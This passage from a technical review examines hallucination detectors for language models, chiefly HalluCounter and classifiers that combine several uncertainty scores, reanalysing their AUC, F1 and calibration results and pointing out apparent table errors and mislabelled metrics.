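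The one test on a commercial generator, GPT-4o-mini, has the same limitation. HalluCounter flagged 13.5% of the *Jeopardy!* questions and 22.6% of the Kaggle questions, with confidences of 90% and 83%. Urlana and colleagues report no F1 or AUC for these answers, so the test doesn't show whether the flags were correct.

### Results by generator

The table gives F1 and then AUC for classifiers trained and tested on Qwen's labels. The F1 values appear to be weighted F1 rather than F1 for the hallucinated class.

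| Generator | *Jeopardy!*: trees, six ratings | *Jeopardy!*: BERT, six ratings | *Jeopardy!*: BERT, ratings and text | Kaggle: trees, six ratings | Kaggle: BERT, six ratings | Kaggle: BERT, ratings and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.68 | 0.85 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.76 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.71 |
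| Mistral-7B | 0.68 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.89 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.56 / 0.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.62 / 0.70 | 0.61 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.78 | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.65 / 0.70 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.75 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Mixed | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.83 |

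With the six ratings as input, BERT and the decision-tree classifiers have average AUCs within 0.01 of each other on both question collections. For individual generators, BERT usually scores 0.01 to 0.04 higher, but it scores lower on Llama-3-70B's *Jeopardy!* answers (0.53 against 0.60) and on Mistral's Kaggle answers (0.51 against 0.55). Adding the text raises BERT's average AUC over the six generators from 0.75 to 0.84 on *Jeopardy!* and from about 0.67 to 0.73 on the Kaggle sets.

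The gain from adding the text varies widely between generators. On *Jeopardy!*, the text raises BERT's AUC by 0.25 for Llama-3-70B and 0.10 for Mistral, but adds nothing for Llama-3-8B, where the AUC is already 0.90 with the ratings alone. On the Kaggle sets, the average F1 rises by only about 0.01, and it falls slightly for Gemma and Llama-3-70B.

The decision trees rely mostly on agreement between answers. On *Jeopardy!*, their average AUC is 0.62 with the question–answer ratings, 0.72 with the answer–answer ratings and 0.75 with all six. On the Kaggle sets, the figures are 0.53, 0.64 and 0.67, so the question–answer ratings alone are barely better than chance there. These results show that also rating each answer against the question improves AUC by about 0.03, which is a weaker claim than Urlana and colleagues' conclusion that consistency between answers isn't enough to detect hallucinations.

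BERT shows the same pattern once a mistake in the summary tables is corrected. Those tables swap BERT's results for the question–answer and answer–answer ratings, as the detailed tables by category show. Without the correction, BERT would appear to learn mainly from the question–answer ratings.

Llama-3-70B's *Jeopardy!* answers are an exception. The answer–answer ratings give the trees an AUC of 0.54 and BERT 0.48, while the question–answer ratings give them 0.61 and 0.67. BERT therefore does worse with all six ratings than with the three question–answer ratings alone. A generator that repeats the same wrong answer would produce these low answer–answer AUCs, because its hallucinated answers would agree with each other as well as its correct ones do. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the answer–answer ratings work well on the same model's Kaggle answers, with AUCs of 0.77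 for the trees and 0.80 for BERT.

The number of repeated answers made little difference. When the researchers repeated the test with three and five answers per question instead of ten, no generator's AUC changed by more than 0.02 between three and ten. The scores in that test match the decision trees' results. Three answers require less than a third of the sampling and three pairwise comparisons instead of 45, which removes much of the practical objection to consistency methods for questions like these.

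### What BERT gains from the text

Adding the text helps BERT most on mathematics. For the mixed answers, it raises BERT's AUC from 0.72 to 0.84 on MathQA and from 0.72 to 0.81 on MathQSA. The gains are smaller on GK (0.78 to 0.83) and SciQ (0.79 to 0.82). The decision trees, which use six ratings, score 0.70 on MathQA, 0.68 on MathQSA, and 0.76 on both GK and SciQ.

The gain could come from BERT using the text to interpret the ratings, for example by learning that disagreement matters less when an answer can be phrased in many ways. BERT might instead learn which kinds of question the generators usually get wrong, or which forms of answer are usually wrong, and make little use of the ratings. Urlana and colleagues didn't train a BERT on the question and answer alone, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. *PARALLAX* (2026), a comparison of 22 detectors, includes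 a similar control, a classifier that receives only a representation of the text. When that classifier scores highly, the other detectors may be succeeding because of differences in wording.

A smaller experiment in HalluCounter suggests that surface features carry some information. The trees were also given each answer's length and number of punctuation marks. Adding these to all six ratings raised the trees' AUC from about 0.70 to 0.74 on the human-labelled Kaggle answers, but only from about 0.84 to 0.85 on *Jeopardy!* On the Kaggle answers, this closed most of the gap to BERT, which reads the text and had an AUC of 0.76.

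The size of the gain also depends on the labels. For TinyLlama's *Jeopardy!* answers, adding the text raises BERT's AUC by 0.06 under Qwen's labels but by 0.24 under string matching (from 0.66 to 0.90). A likely reason is that, with the text, a classifier can learn which correct wordings string matching marks as wrong, and so predict the labels well without being any better at spotting factual errors.

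The string-match results for *Jeopardy!* also contain copying errors, which is a reason to prefer the results under Qwen's labels:

- The summary row for BERT on Phi's answers repeats all 18 of TinyLlama's numbers. The detailed table puts the AUC with text at 0.86, not 0.90.
- The row for BERT on Gemma's answers, apart from the version with text, matches Llama-3-8B's in 13 of 15 numbers.
- The row for the trees on Gemma's answers matches the trees' average for Gemma on the Kaggle sets to within 0.01. The detailed table doesn't help, because its Gemma entries are copies of Llama-3-8B's. The paper therefore contains no usable string-match result for the trees on Gemma's *Jeopardy!* answers.

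### The human-labelled answers

On the answers that people labelled, the trees appear to do much better than BERT. They reach an AUC of 0.84 for *Jeopardy!* and about 0.70 for the Kaggle sets. BERT, given only the ratings, scores 0.50 on both, whichever selection of ratings it uses.

BERT's result in this test is more likely due to a failed training run or a mistake in preparing the input than to a weakness of BERT. Its AUC is exactly 0.50 in all six *Jeopardy!* categories, which is what happens when a classifier gives every answer the same score. On the mixed test set, which combines generators in a similar way, BERT reached AUCs of 0.85 and 0.75 with the same six ratings. Human and machine labels differ on some answers, but this could hardly reduce BERT to chance without also hurting the decision trees.

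The version of BERT that reads the text did work, so it offers a fairer comparison with the trees. On *Jeopardy!*, when trained on Qwen's labels, it averages an F1 of 0.65 and an AUC of 0.81 over all six categories, below the trees' 0.74 and 0.84. The summary table's figures for BERT, 0.64 and 0.82, cover only the science category. When trained on string-match labels, BERT and the trees are practically tied, with an AUC of 0.82 each.

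On the Kaggle sets, BERT with text has the higher AUC (0.76 against 0.70), but the decision trees have the higher F1 (0.77 against 0.68). Much of BERT's shortfall in F1 comes from SciQ, where it ranks answers reasonably well (AUC 0.71) but its threshold doesn't suit them (F1 0.44).

BERT's large advantage on *Jeopardy!* therefore appears only when the same automatic method labelled both the training and test data. This may be because BERT learned some patterns specific to that method, but the human-labelled set also has different questions, and the study wasn't designed to test this explanation.

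### The column labelled balanced accuracy

Urlana and colleagues report a third metric, labeled "B-ACC" for balanced accuracy, but the values in their tables can't be balanced accuracy. For the trees on TinyLlama's Kaggle answers, the reported B-ACC is 0.93 and the AUC is 0.68. An average balanced accuracy of 0.93 requires an average AUC of at least 0.86, or 0.85 after allowing for rounding. Every TinyLlama result in the two summary tables has an AUC too low for its reported B-ACC. On MathQA alone, the B-ACC is 1 and the AUC is 0.66, but a detector with perfect balanced accuracy makes no errors and must have an AUC of 1.

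Some values are also too low. On Phi's GK answers, the table by question set gives BERT an accuracy of 0.85 and a "B-ACC" of 0.37. If balanced accuracy were 0.37, the true positive and true negative rates would add up to 0.74, so neither could exceed 0.74. Accuracy is a weighted average of the two rates, so it couldn't reach 0.85.

The failed BERT runs help identify what the "B-ACC" column contains. On the human-labelled MathQA answers, BERT with only the contradiction ratings has an F1 of 0.95, an AUC of 0.50 and a "B-ACC" of 0.97. With all six ratings, its F1 is 0, but its AUC and "B-ACC" are unchanged. BERT flagged every answer in the first run and none in the second. Balanced accuracy would be 0.50 both times, while ordinary accuracy would drop from 0.97 to 0.03. The area under the precision-recall curve would equal the base rate both times, so it fits the printed values if 97% of the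 answers are hallucinated.

The F1 values fit the same explanation. With base rate π, a detector that flags everything has a weighted F1 of 2π²/(1 + π), because its F1 for the correct class is 0. If the detector flags nothing, the weighted F1 is 2(1 − π)²/(2 − π). Putting the "B-ACC" values into these formulas as base rates gives almost exactly the F1 scores the study reports for the failed runs.

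| Human-labelled answers | "B-ACC" | F1 if it flags everything: calculated / printed | F1 if it flags nothing: calculated / printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and humanities | 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.17 / 0.17 |
| Geography and travel | 0.40 | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.45 / 0.45 |
| MathQA | 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.00 / 0 |
| SciQ | 0.47 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.37 / 0.37 |
| GK | 0.32 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.55 / 0.55 |

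The small difference for MathQA is within rounding. If BERT flagged every answer, F1 for the hallucinated class alone would be 0.80 for arts and humanities, but the printed value is 0.52. One column departs from the pattern, because the printed *Jeopardy!* F1 equals the base rate for BERT trained on string-match labels with only the contradiction ratings. Only the study's code could confirm which functions produced the numbers, but no other common metric fits this many of them.

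Measured by AUC, the trees work best on Llama-3-8B's *Jeopardy!* answers (0.88), followed by TinyLlama's (0.75) and Llama-3-70B's (0.60), and they do better than chance on all three. The mislabelled column shows 0.93 for TinyLlama, 0.79 for Llama-3-8B and 0.44 for Llama-3-70B. Read as balanced accuracy, these values would wrongly suggest that the detector works best on the smallest model and does worse than chance on the largest. TinyLlama's value is high mainly because most of that model's answers are wrong.

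Weighted F1 has a similar weakness. On the human-labelled MathQA answers, the BERT that flags everything has an F1 of 0.95 and an AUC of 0.50, while the trees have a lower F1 of 0.87 but a higher AUC of 0.67. *HalluScan* includes a baseline that gives every answer the majority label. HalluCounter's tables have no such baseline, so a reader can't tell how much of a high F1 comes from the base rate.

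### Comparison with other detectors

The published version of HalluCounter compares the method with eight others. The table leaves out the "B-ACC" column because its Kaggle values are identical to the F1 values in every row.

| Method | Uses hallucination labels | *Jeopardy!* F1 | *Jeopardy!* AUC | Kaggle F1 | Kaggle AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCounter | Yes | 0.743 | 0.82 | 0.782 | 0.76 |
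| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.668 | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.773 |
| HaloScope | No, trains on unlabelled answers | 0.323 | 0.584 | 0.402 | 0.600 |
| SelfCheckGPT | No | 0.651 | 0.811 | 0.674 | 0.755 |
| InterrogateLLM | No | 0.427 | 0.813 | 0.671 | 0.899 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.487 | 0.505 | 0.678 | 0.606 |
| Length-normalised entropy | No | 0.441 | 0.70 | 0.707 | 0.567 |
| Lexical similarity | No | 0.442 | 0.498 | 0.711 | 0.558 |
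| EigenScore | No | 0.437 | 0.496 | 0.658 | 0.501 |

For SelfCheckGPT in this table, Urlana and colleagues used a prompting variant instead of the NLI version. It prompts Qwen2.5-32B to check whether a given context supports the answer, and averages the replies. This needs no hallucination labels, but it relies on a much larger model than BERT or DeBERTa, and the same model labelled HalluCounter's training data.

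InterrogateLLM gives a language model the answer and has it reconstruct the question ten times. It then measures how similar the reconstructed questions are to the original, on the assumption that a wrong answer will lead to a different question. Urlana and colleagues accepted an answer as correct if the average similarity was above 0.91. They used Llama-3-8B both to answer the questions and to reconstruct them, so InterrogateLLM and HalluCounter may have been tested on different answers.

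The paper reports that HalluCounter beats SelfCheckGPT by an average of 10% and InterrogateLLM by 21%, which are percentage-point differences in F1. HalluCounter's average AUC is 0.007 higher than SelfCheckGPT's but 0.066 lower than InterrogateLLM's, because InterrogateLLM scored 0.899 on the Kaggle sets. HalluCounter and the two untrained methods rank the *Jeopardy!* answers almost equally well, with AUCs between 0.811 and 0.82. Their F1 scores range from 0.427 to 0.743, which suggests that the methods differ mainly in their thresholds. HalluCounter learned its threshold from thousands of labelled answers to similar questions, while InterrogateLLM used a fixed one.

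It is also unclear which detector and test set produced HalluCounter's Kaggle scores in the comparison, an F1 of 0.782 and an AUC of 0.76, because the paper names neither. On the human-labelled answers, the trees reached an F1 of 0.78 and an AUC of 0.69, while BERT with text reached an F1 of 0.68 and an AUC of 0.76, so neither detector matches both scores. BERT with the entailment and contradiction ratings matches both, but on the mixed test set with machine labels. The table could therefore combine the best scores of two detectors or come from another test set. If it used the trees' AUC of 0.69, HalluCounter would rank below SelfCheckGPT by that metric.

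On *Jeopardy!*, SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's hidden-state probe, scores clearly lower than HalluCounter in both F1 and AUC. On the Kaggle sets, its F1 is lower but its AUC is slightly higher. The HalluCounter paper gives no details of the layer or training answers used for SAPLMA, and both can make a large difference to a probe's performance.

The other four untrained methods look very weak on *Jeopardy!*, where three of them have AUCs within 0.01 of chance. Perplexity rescales the average negative log-probability, and length-normalised entropy averages a similar quantity over several sampled answers. Lexical similarity measures how many words the samples share, and EigenScore measures how much the generator's internal activations vary between samples.

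There are signs that the test, rather than the scores, caused the poor results. For lexical similarity and EigenScore, the AUC on *Jeopardy!* equals the "B-ACC" value to three decimals, and for perplexity the two differ by 0.001. This would happen if AUC was computed from yes/no flags and "B-ACC" was true balanced accuracy here. The F1 values of about 0.44 for length-normalised entropy, lexical similarity and EigenScore also match the weighted F1 of a detector that flags every answer when 59% of the answers are hallucinated. The human-labelled *Jeopardy!* answers would have that rate if their categories had the same proportions as the main test set. A bad threshold could therefore have hidden whatever ability these scores had to detect hallucinations. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark with a wider range of tasks, perplexity and lexical similarity both perform well above chance on average.

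The study also doesn't compare the trees with an untrained NLI contradiction score computed from the same ten answers. That comparison would best isolate the value of training, because the score would use almost the same information as the trees' answer–answer ratings, and any difference in AUC would come from the labels. SelfCheckGPT with Qwen differs from HalluCounter both in training and in the model that compares the answers. If Qwen is the stronger comparison model, its advantage could have offset a benefit from the labels and produced the near tie in AUC.

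### Training on one question collection and testing on the other

Urlana and colleagues also trained HalluCounter on *Jeopardy!* questions and tested it on the Kaggle questions, and vice versa. When the training and test questions come from the same collection, the results match those of the BERT classifier with text, which was trained on string-match labels and tested on the human-labelled answers.

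| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | AUC as printed | "B-ACC" as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jeopardy!* | *Jeopardy!* | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Kaggle | *Jeopardy!* | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Kaggle | Kaggle | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| *Jeopardy!* | Kaggle | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

When tested on *Jeopardy!* clues, BERT does almost as well after training on Kaggle questions (AUC 0.79) as after training on *Jeopardy!* itself (0.82). When tested on Kaggle questions, it appears to do better after training on *Jeopardy!* (0.80) than after training on Kaggle questions (0.76).

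That last result probably comes from two swapped numbers. If "B-ACC" is the area under the precision-recall curve, a constant score would average 0.68 on the four human-labelled Kaggle sets, the mean of their base rates. A detector with an AUC of 0.80 should have a larger area than that, but the table lists 0.61. Swapping the two values gives an AUC of 0.61 and an area of 0.80, in line with the study's other Kaggle results. Training on *Jeopardy!* would then lower the AUC on the Kaggle questions by 0.15 instead of raising it by 0.04. The F1 of 0.77 doesn't show whether the values were swapped, because weighted F1 can be high on the two mathematics sets even for a detector that can't tell hallucinated answers from correct ones there.

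The researchers also applied HalluCounter to HaluEval, a benchmark that includes summaries and dialogue as well as questions. The published version reports accuracies of 0.70 for summaries, 0.78 for questions and 0.93 for dialogue, compared with 0.61, 0.57 and 0.69 for SelfCheckGPT. An earlier preprint by Urlana and colleagues shows that these numbers come from two training sets. Training on *Jeopardy!* gave 0.60, 0.77 and 0.93, and training on the Kaggle questions gave 0.70, 0.78 and 0.90. The published table contains the better result for each task, which can only be chosen once the test scores are known. HalluCounter beats SelfCheckGPT on questions and dialogue with either training set, but on summaries the version trained on *Jeopardy!* is no better than SelfCheckGPT.

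## Training a classifier on many uncertainty scores at once

Chauhan and colleagues train classifiers on up to 19 untrained scores and, unlike Urlana and colleagues, compare the classifiers with each of those scores alone. The best classifier has a higher AUC than the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of generator and task. On short answers, its AUC is 0.03 higher on average.

### The tunable weighted average

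The study extends earlier work by Bouchard and Chauhan, who combined confidence scores in a weighted average,

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. A search program tries many sets of weights on labelled answers and keeps the set with the highest AUC. It can also choose the weights and a threshold together to maximise F1.

Bouchard and Chauhan tested a weighted average of uncertainty scores with four generators (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini-1.0-Pro and Gemini-1.5-Flash) on six sets of 1,000 questions. The scores came from 15 samples per question, from token probabilities where the service returned them, and from three language models that rated each answer. On answers held out from tuning, the weighted average beat every component score in 18 of the 24 combinations of generator and question set by AUC, and in 16 by F1. They computed F1 with correct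 answers as the positive class, so it isn't comparable with F1 for hallucinated answers.

No single type of score was reliably best. A consistency score was best in 11 combinations, a judge's rating in eight and a token-probability score in five. Consistency scores did worst where the samples hardly varied. On two multiple-choice sets, Gemini-1.5-Flash repeated its original answer in at least 99% of samples, and the consistency scores had AUCs of only 0.46 to 0.56. On one of those sets, average token probability had an AUC of 0.93.

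Extra samples also help more when a generator rarely changes its answer. On CSQA, one of the multiple-choice sets, GPT-4o repeated its original answer in 90% of samples, and the AUCs of the consistency scores rose from 0.54–0.57 with one sample to 0.75–0.80 with 15. If a generator gives a different answer once in ten tries, three samples will all match the original 73% of the time. HalluCounter's finding that three answers work almost as well as ten may therefore not hold for generators that vary less.

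### From several scores to one probability

Chauhan and colleagues compare the weighted average with logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees. The example below applies logistic regression to the fax clue. One input is P(True), the probability the generator gives to the word "True" when it reads the question and its own answer and classifies the answer as true or false. The non-contradiction values follow from the ten answers to the clue, and the token probability for "Modem" is the geometric mean of 0.7 and 0.9. The other values and the weights are invented.

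| Score | "Modem" (wrong) | "Fax machine" (right) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-contradiction probability | 0.67 | 0.11 | 3 |
| Average token probability | 0.79 | 0.60 | 1 |
| P(True) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 4 |

With a constant of −4.5, the sum for "Modem" is

−4.5 + 3 × 0.67 + 1 × 0.79 + 4 × 0.30 = −0.50,

and the logistic function turns this into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^0.50), or 0.38. The sum for "Fax machine" is 0.03, which gives 0.51. The right answer comes out ahead although two of the three scores favour the wrong one, because the classifier gives P(True) the largest weight.

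A weighted average with the same proportions (3/8, 1/8 and 4/8) gives 0.50 and 0.57, so it puts the answers in the same order. The two methods always give the same order, and therefore the same AUC, when none of the logistic weights is negative. Logistic regression can also give a score a negative weight, and it can use the constant and the size of the weights to match its probabilities to the base rate.

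A random forest averages the predictions of several hundred decision trees. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the labelled answers and can use only a random selection of the scores at each split. Unlike logistic regression, a forest can give a score more influence in one part of its range than in another.

### Generators, tasks and labels

The four generators are Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The short-answer tasks use 1,000 questions from each of five datasets: BigMath and OpenR1-Math (mathematics), HotpotQA and SimpleQA (factual questions), and DROP (reading comprehension). The code task uses 1,052 Python programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and its labels come from running each program against test cases.

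For the long-answer tasks, the generators wrote paragraphs about 500 rivers and 84 edible mushrooms. A language model split each paragraph into about 32 claims and checked each one against the Wikipedia article on its subject. The detectors score each claim separately. Between 39% and 53% of the claims were unsupported, depending on the generator and topic.

The researchers drew ten samples per question in every task, but the scores differ. For code, a language model judges whether two programs would always produce the same output, replacing the NLI comparison. For long answers, six of the eight scores come from a graph that connects each claim to the samples that entail it. The simplest of these, degree centrality, is the average probability that a sample entails the claim.

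Each result is an average over 25 random splits, with 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. For short answers, this means 700 training answers and 300 test answers.

### How much combining adds

The table gives the AUC of the best single score and then of the best classifier on the short-answer tasks.

| Generator | BigMath | OpenR1-Math | DROP | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
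| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.857 / 0.850 | 0.861 / 0.902 | 0.699 / 0.741 | 0.818 / 0.822 | 0.817 / 0.832 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.824 / 0.882 | 0.832 / 0.898 | 0.687 / 0.740 | 0.807 / 0.841 | 0.845 / 0.863 |
| GPT-4o | 0.839 / 0.853 | 0.811 / 0.819 | 0.715 / 0.767 | 0.737 / 0.771 | 0.838 / 0.874 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.846 / 0.878 | 0.738 / 0.778 | 0.647 / 0.703 | 0.758 / 0.785 | 0.784 / 0.782 |

The largest gain is 0.066, for Gemini-2.5-Pro on OpenR1-Math. The two exceptions are Gemini-2.5-Flash on BigMath, where P(True) alone does slightly better, and GPT-4o-mini on SimpleQA, where the results are effectively tied. The gains are smaller for code (0.01 to 0.02) and range from about 0.01 to 0.04 for long answers.

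Chauhan and colleagues chose the best single score by its AUC on the test data. This favours the single scores, because in practice someone would have to choose one using other data. But they also picked the best of the four classifiers after seeing the test results, which favours the classifiers. Using the same type of classifier everywhere removes that second advantage. The next table compares each type of classifier with the best single score, using AUCs rounded to two decimals, and gives each type's expected calibration error (ECE).

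| Classifier | Higher AUC | Equal | Lower AUC | Average ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 25 | 5 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Random forest | 24 | 5 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Weighted average | 24 | 6 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 19 | 6 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Logistic regression still beats a baseline chosen with hindsight in 25 of 32 cases, so the advantage of combining scores doesn't depend on picking the right classifier after seeing the results.

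Labels help more than the 0.03 average gain suggests, because they are also needed to choose the best single score for each combination. The best single score across all 20 short-answer combinations is entailment probability, which measures how strongly the answer and the samples entail each other and has an average AUC of 0.75. Choosing the best score for each combination raises the average to 0.79, and using the best classifier raises it to 0.82. About half the benefit of labels therefore comes from choosing a suitable score and half from combining scores.

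Training doesn't always find the best combination. On OpenR1-Math with Gemini-2.5-Flash, a weighted average of the scores reached an AUC of only 0.80, although giving all the weight to P(True) would have reached 0.86. Either the search didn't find that solution or the chosen weights overfit the training answers. The random forest reached 0.90 on the same answers.

The study's 95% intervals for short answers, mostly ±0.01 or ±0.02, are probably too narrow because all 25 splits reuse the same 1,000 answers. Only about 60 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's HotpotQA answers were wrong, and with that few, a standard approximation gives an interval of about ±0.06 for an AUC of 0.84. The difference between two detectors tested on the same answers is more certain than either AUC, but a gain of 0.03 in one combination of generator and task could still be partly chance. The consistency of the gains across generators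 and tasks is stronger evidence than any single gain.

### The best score depends on the generator

A score that works well for one generator can be almost useless for another, even on the same questions.

| AUC | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: best token-probability score | 0.611 | 0.542 | 0.842 | 0.781 |
| SimpleQA: best score without token probabilities | 0.816 | 0.845 | 0.840 | 0.778 |
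| SimpleQA: P(True) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| OpenR1-Math: best token-probability score | 0.697 | 0.617 | 0.806 | 0.713 |
| OpenR1-Math: best score without token probabilities | 0.688 | 0.832 | 0.783 | 0.739 |
| OpenR1-Math: P(True) | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

On SimpleQA, the best token-probability score separates GPT-4o's right and wrong answers well but is close to chance for Gemini-2.5-Pro. The calibration results suggest that this is because Gemini-2.5-Pro gives nearly every answer, right or wrong, a probability close to 1. All six of its token-probability scores have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.46, which is also the share of its answers that are wrong. Its samples still disagree more when it is wrong, so the consistency scores work.

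P(True) shows the opposite pattern on OpenR1-Math, where it works much better for the two Gemini models than for the GPT models. Gemini-2.5-Flash also labelled the answers, so its P(True) could share errors with the labels. That is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because both human annotators agreed with at least 98.8% of the labels they checked on this set, and P(True) also works well for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which didn't label any answers.

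### Leaving out samples or token probabilities

For the short-answer tasks, Chauhan and colleagues also trained classifiers on two smaller sets of scores. One set contains only scores that don't require token probabilities, and nearly all are consistency scores. The other contains the six token-probability scores that don't require samples. The table gives average AUCs over the 20 combinations.

| Scores available | Best single score | Best classifier | Combinations where the classifier is better |
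|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.722 | 0.729 | 11 of 20 |
| Scores without token probabilities | 0.758 | 0.787 | 19 of 20 |
| All scores | 0.788 | 0.819 | 18 of 20 |

Combining the six token-probability scores adds little because they all summarise the same list of probabilities. For Gemini-2.5-Flash on BigMath, all six have an AUC of 0.74. Combining scores in a classifier helps most when the scores are wrong on different answers, as may be the case for an exact-match rate and an NLI rating.

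The study concludes that classifiers without token probabilities are nearly as effective as those with every score. Their 19 wins don't support this, because those comparisons are only with single scores that also don't use token probabilities. Their average AUC is 0.03 lower than that of the full classifiers and about the same as that of the best single score of any kind, which they beat in only 10 of 20 combinations. On OpenR1-Math with Gemini-2.5-Flash, the AUC is 0.785 without token probabilities and 0.902 with every score. Much of that gap probably comes from P(True), which needs token probabilities.

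On HotpotQA with the same generator, the smaller set appears to do better (0.857 against 0.822), but the three sets of scores don't seem to have been tested on exactly the same data. The best single score without token probabilities has an AUC of 0.828 there, while the best in the full set has only 0.818. The full set includes the smaller one, so its best score couldn't be lower on the same answers and splits. Three other combinations have the same problem, by 0.004 or less, so small differences between the rows of the table mean little.

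The study doesn't test combining token probabilities with P(True) without sampled answers. This would need only one short extra call to the generator per answer, so it could be an option that uses much less compute for models whose P(True) works well.

### How many labels are needed

For short answers, the researchers trained each classifier on between 100 and 700 labelled answers. The weighted average often stopped improving after 100 to 200. Logistic regression usually levelled off by 300 but kept improving up to 400 or 500 on some datasets, including OpenR1-Math. The random forest and boosted trees needed about 300 to 500.

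The claim that 100 labels are enough applies only to short answers and code. The smallest training sets for long answers had roughly 270 claims about mushrooms or 1,600 about rivers. Even for short answers, the number of labels can be misleading when few answers are wrong. If 6% are hallucinated, 100 labelled answers contain about six hallucinations for the classifier to learn from.

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) supports the low figure. With 100 labelled answers, combined scores beat the best single score by up to 0.06 in prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves when the least confident answers are rejected, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect rejection. Simple averaging also helped, but only once the scores were on a common scale.

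The two studies got different results with decision trees. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, a single tree generally did poorly. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that their forests and boosted trees do better because combining many trees makes the result less sensitive to the particular training answers. Boosted trees can still overfit. On the river claims, their AUC for Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 0.675 to 0.669 as the training set grew from 20% to 70% of the data.

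### Calibration needs labels more than it needs many scores

The best classifier has the lowest ECE in 29 of 32 combinations, and its advantage over raw scores can be large. For Gemini-2.5-Flash on SimpleQA, the random forest has an ECE of 0.05, compared with 0.18 for entailment probability. The weighted average has an AUC of 0.83 on the same answers, as good as any classifier's, but its ECE is 0.42 because 69% of the answers are wrong and it has no constant term to lower its confidence.

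In one of the exceptions, Gemini-2.5-Flash on OpenR1-Math, the best-calibrated detector is a consistency score based on word similarity. Its ECE is 0.02, but it separates correct from incorrect answers poorly, with an AUC of only 0.64. Its average confidence happens to be close to Gemini's accuracy of 89%.

These comparisons give the classifiers an advantage, because training adjusts their probabilities to the labels while the single scores stay as they are. *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs* (2024) treats recalibration as a separate task that ordinary machine-learning methods can handle. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) points out that such methods also need labelled data. One such method, a logistic regression with the best single score as its only input, would keep that score's AUC, as long as the weight was positive, and would probably remove much of its calibration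 error. Comparing the classifiers with single scores recalibrated in this way would show how much combining several scores improves calibration, but the published results compare the classifiers only with raw scores.

### Testing on a related question set

Chauhan and colleagues also tested whether a classifier trained on one set works on another in the same domain. They paired the two mathematics sets, the two factual sets and the two long-answer topics, and tested each pair in both directions. For code, they trained on one subset of problems and tested on the other. They used the same generator in training and testing.

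The transferred classifier beat the best single score for the new set in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and lost in three. The three losses were by 0.01 in AUC for Gemini-2.5-Flash on BigMath, 0.01 for GPT-4o-mini on SimpleQA and 0.02 for Gemini-2.5-Pro on code. In 13 cases the transferred classifier did as well as one trained on the new set, and in the other 15 its AUC was at most 0.03 lower. As before, the researchers chose the best type of classifier after seeing the test results.

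Because these results are in AUC, they show that the ranking of answers transfers, but not that the probabilities or the threshold do. GPT-4o-mini's base rate of hallucination rises from 11% on HotpotQA to 92% on SimpleQA. If right answers had the same distribution of scores on both datasets, and wrong answers did too, this rise alone would multiply the odds that an answer with a given score is hallucinated by about 93. An answer to which the HotpotQA classifier gave a 10% chance of being hallucinated would then have a 91% chance on SimpleQA. The ranking could be just as good, but a threshold of 0.5 would pass many wrong answers, so correcting the probabilities would require some labeled answers from the new dataset.

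The study didn't test transfer between domains, such as from mathematics to factual questions, or between generators. The differences in token probabilities and P(True) between the Gemini and GPT models suggest that weights learned on one family could work badly on the other.

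## Wrong answers that the model repeats

Consistency scores can catch an error only if the generator sometimes gives a different answer. Urlana and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. The reference answer to a *Jeopardy!* clue is "Goodie", which completes the phrase "an oldie but". All five sampled answers are "Goldfinger", and HalluCounter classified that answer as not hallucinated.

Semantic entropy does not flag these answers either. The five answers form one cluster with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 · ln 1 = 0. Five copies of "Goodie" would also have an entropy of 0, and an NLI model would find full agreement in both cases. A formula or classifier whose only input is the degree of agreement between answers cannot distinguish the two cases.

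Urlana and colleagues manually checked 500 questions from each of four test sets and sorted HalluCounter's errors by cause. They put the "Goldfinger" example under "complete inconsistency", although its answers all agree with each other. The name makes sense if it means that every answer conflicts with the reference, and the table uses it in that sense.

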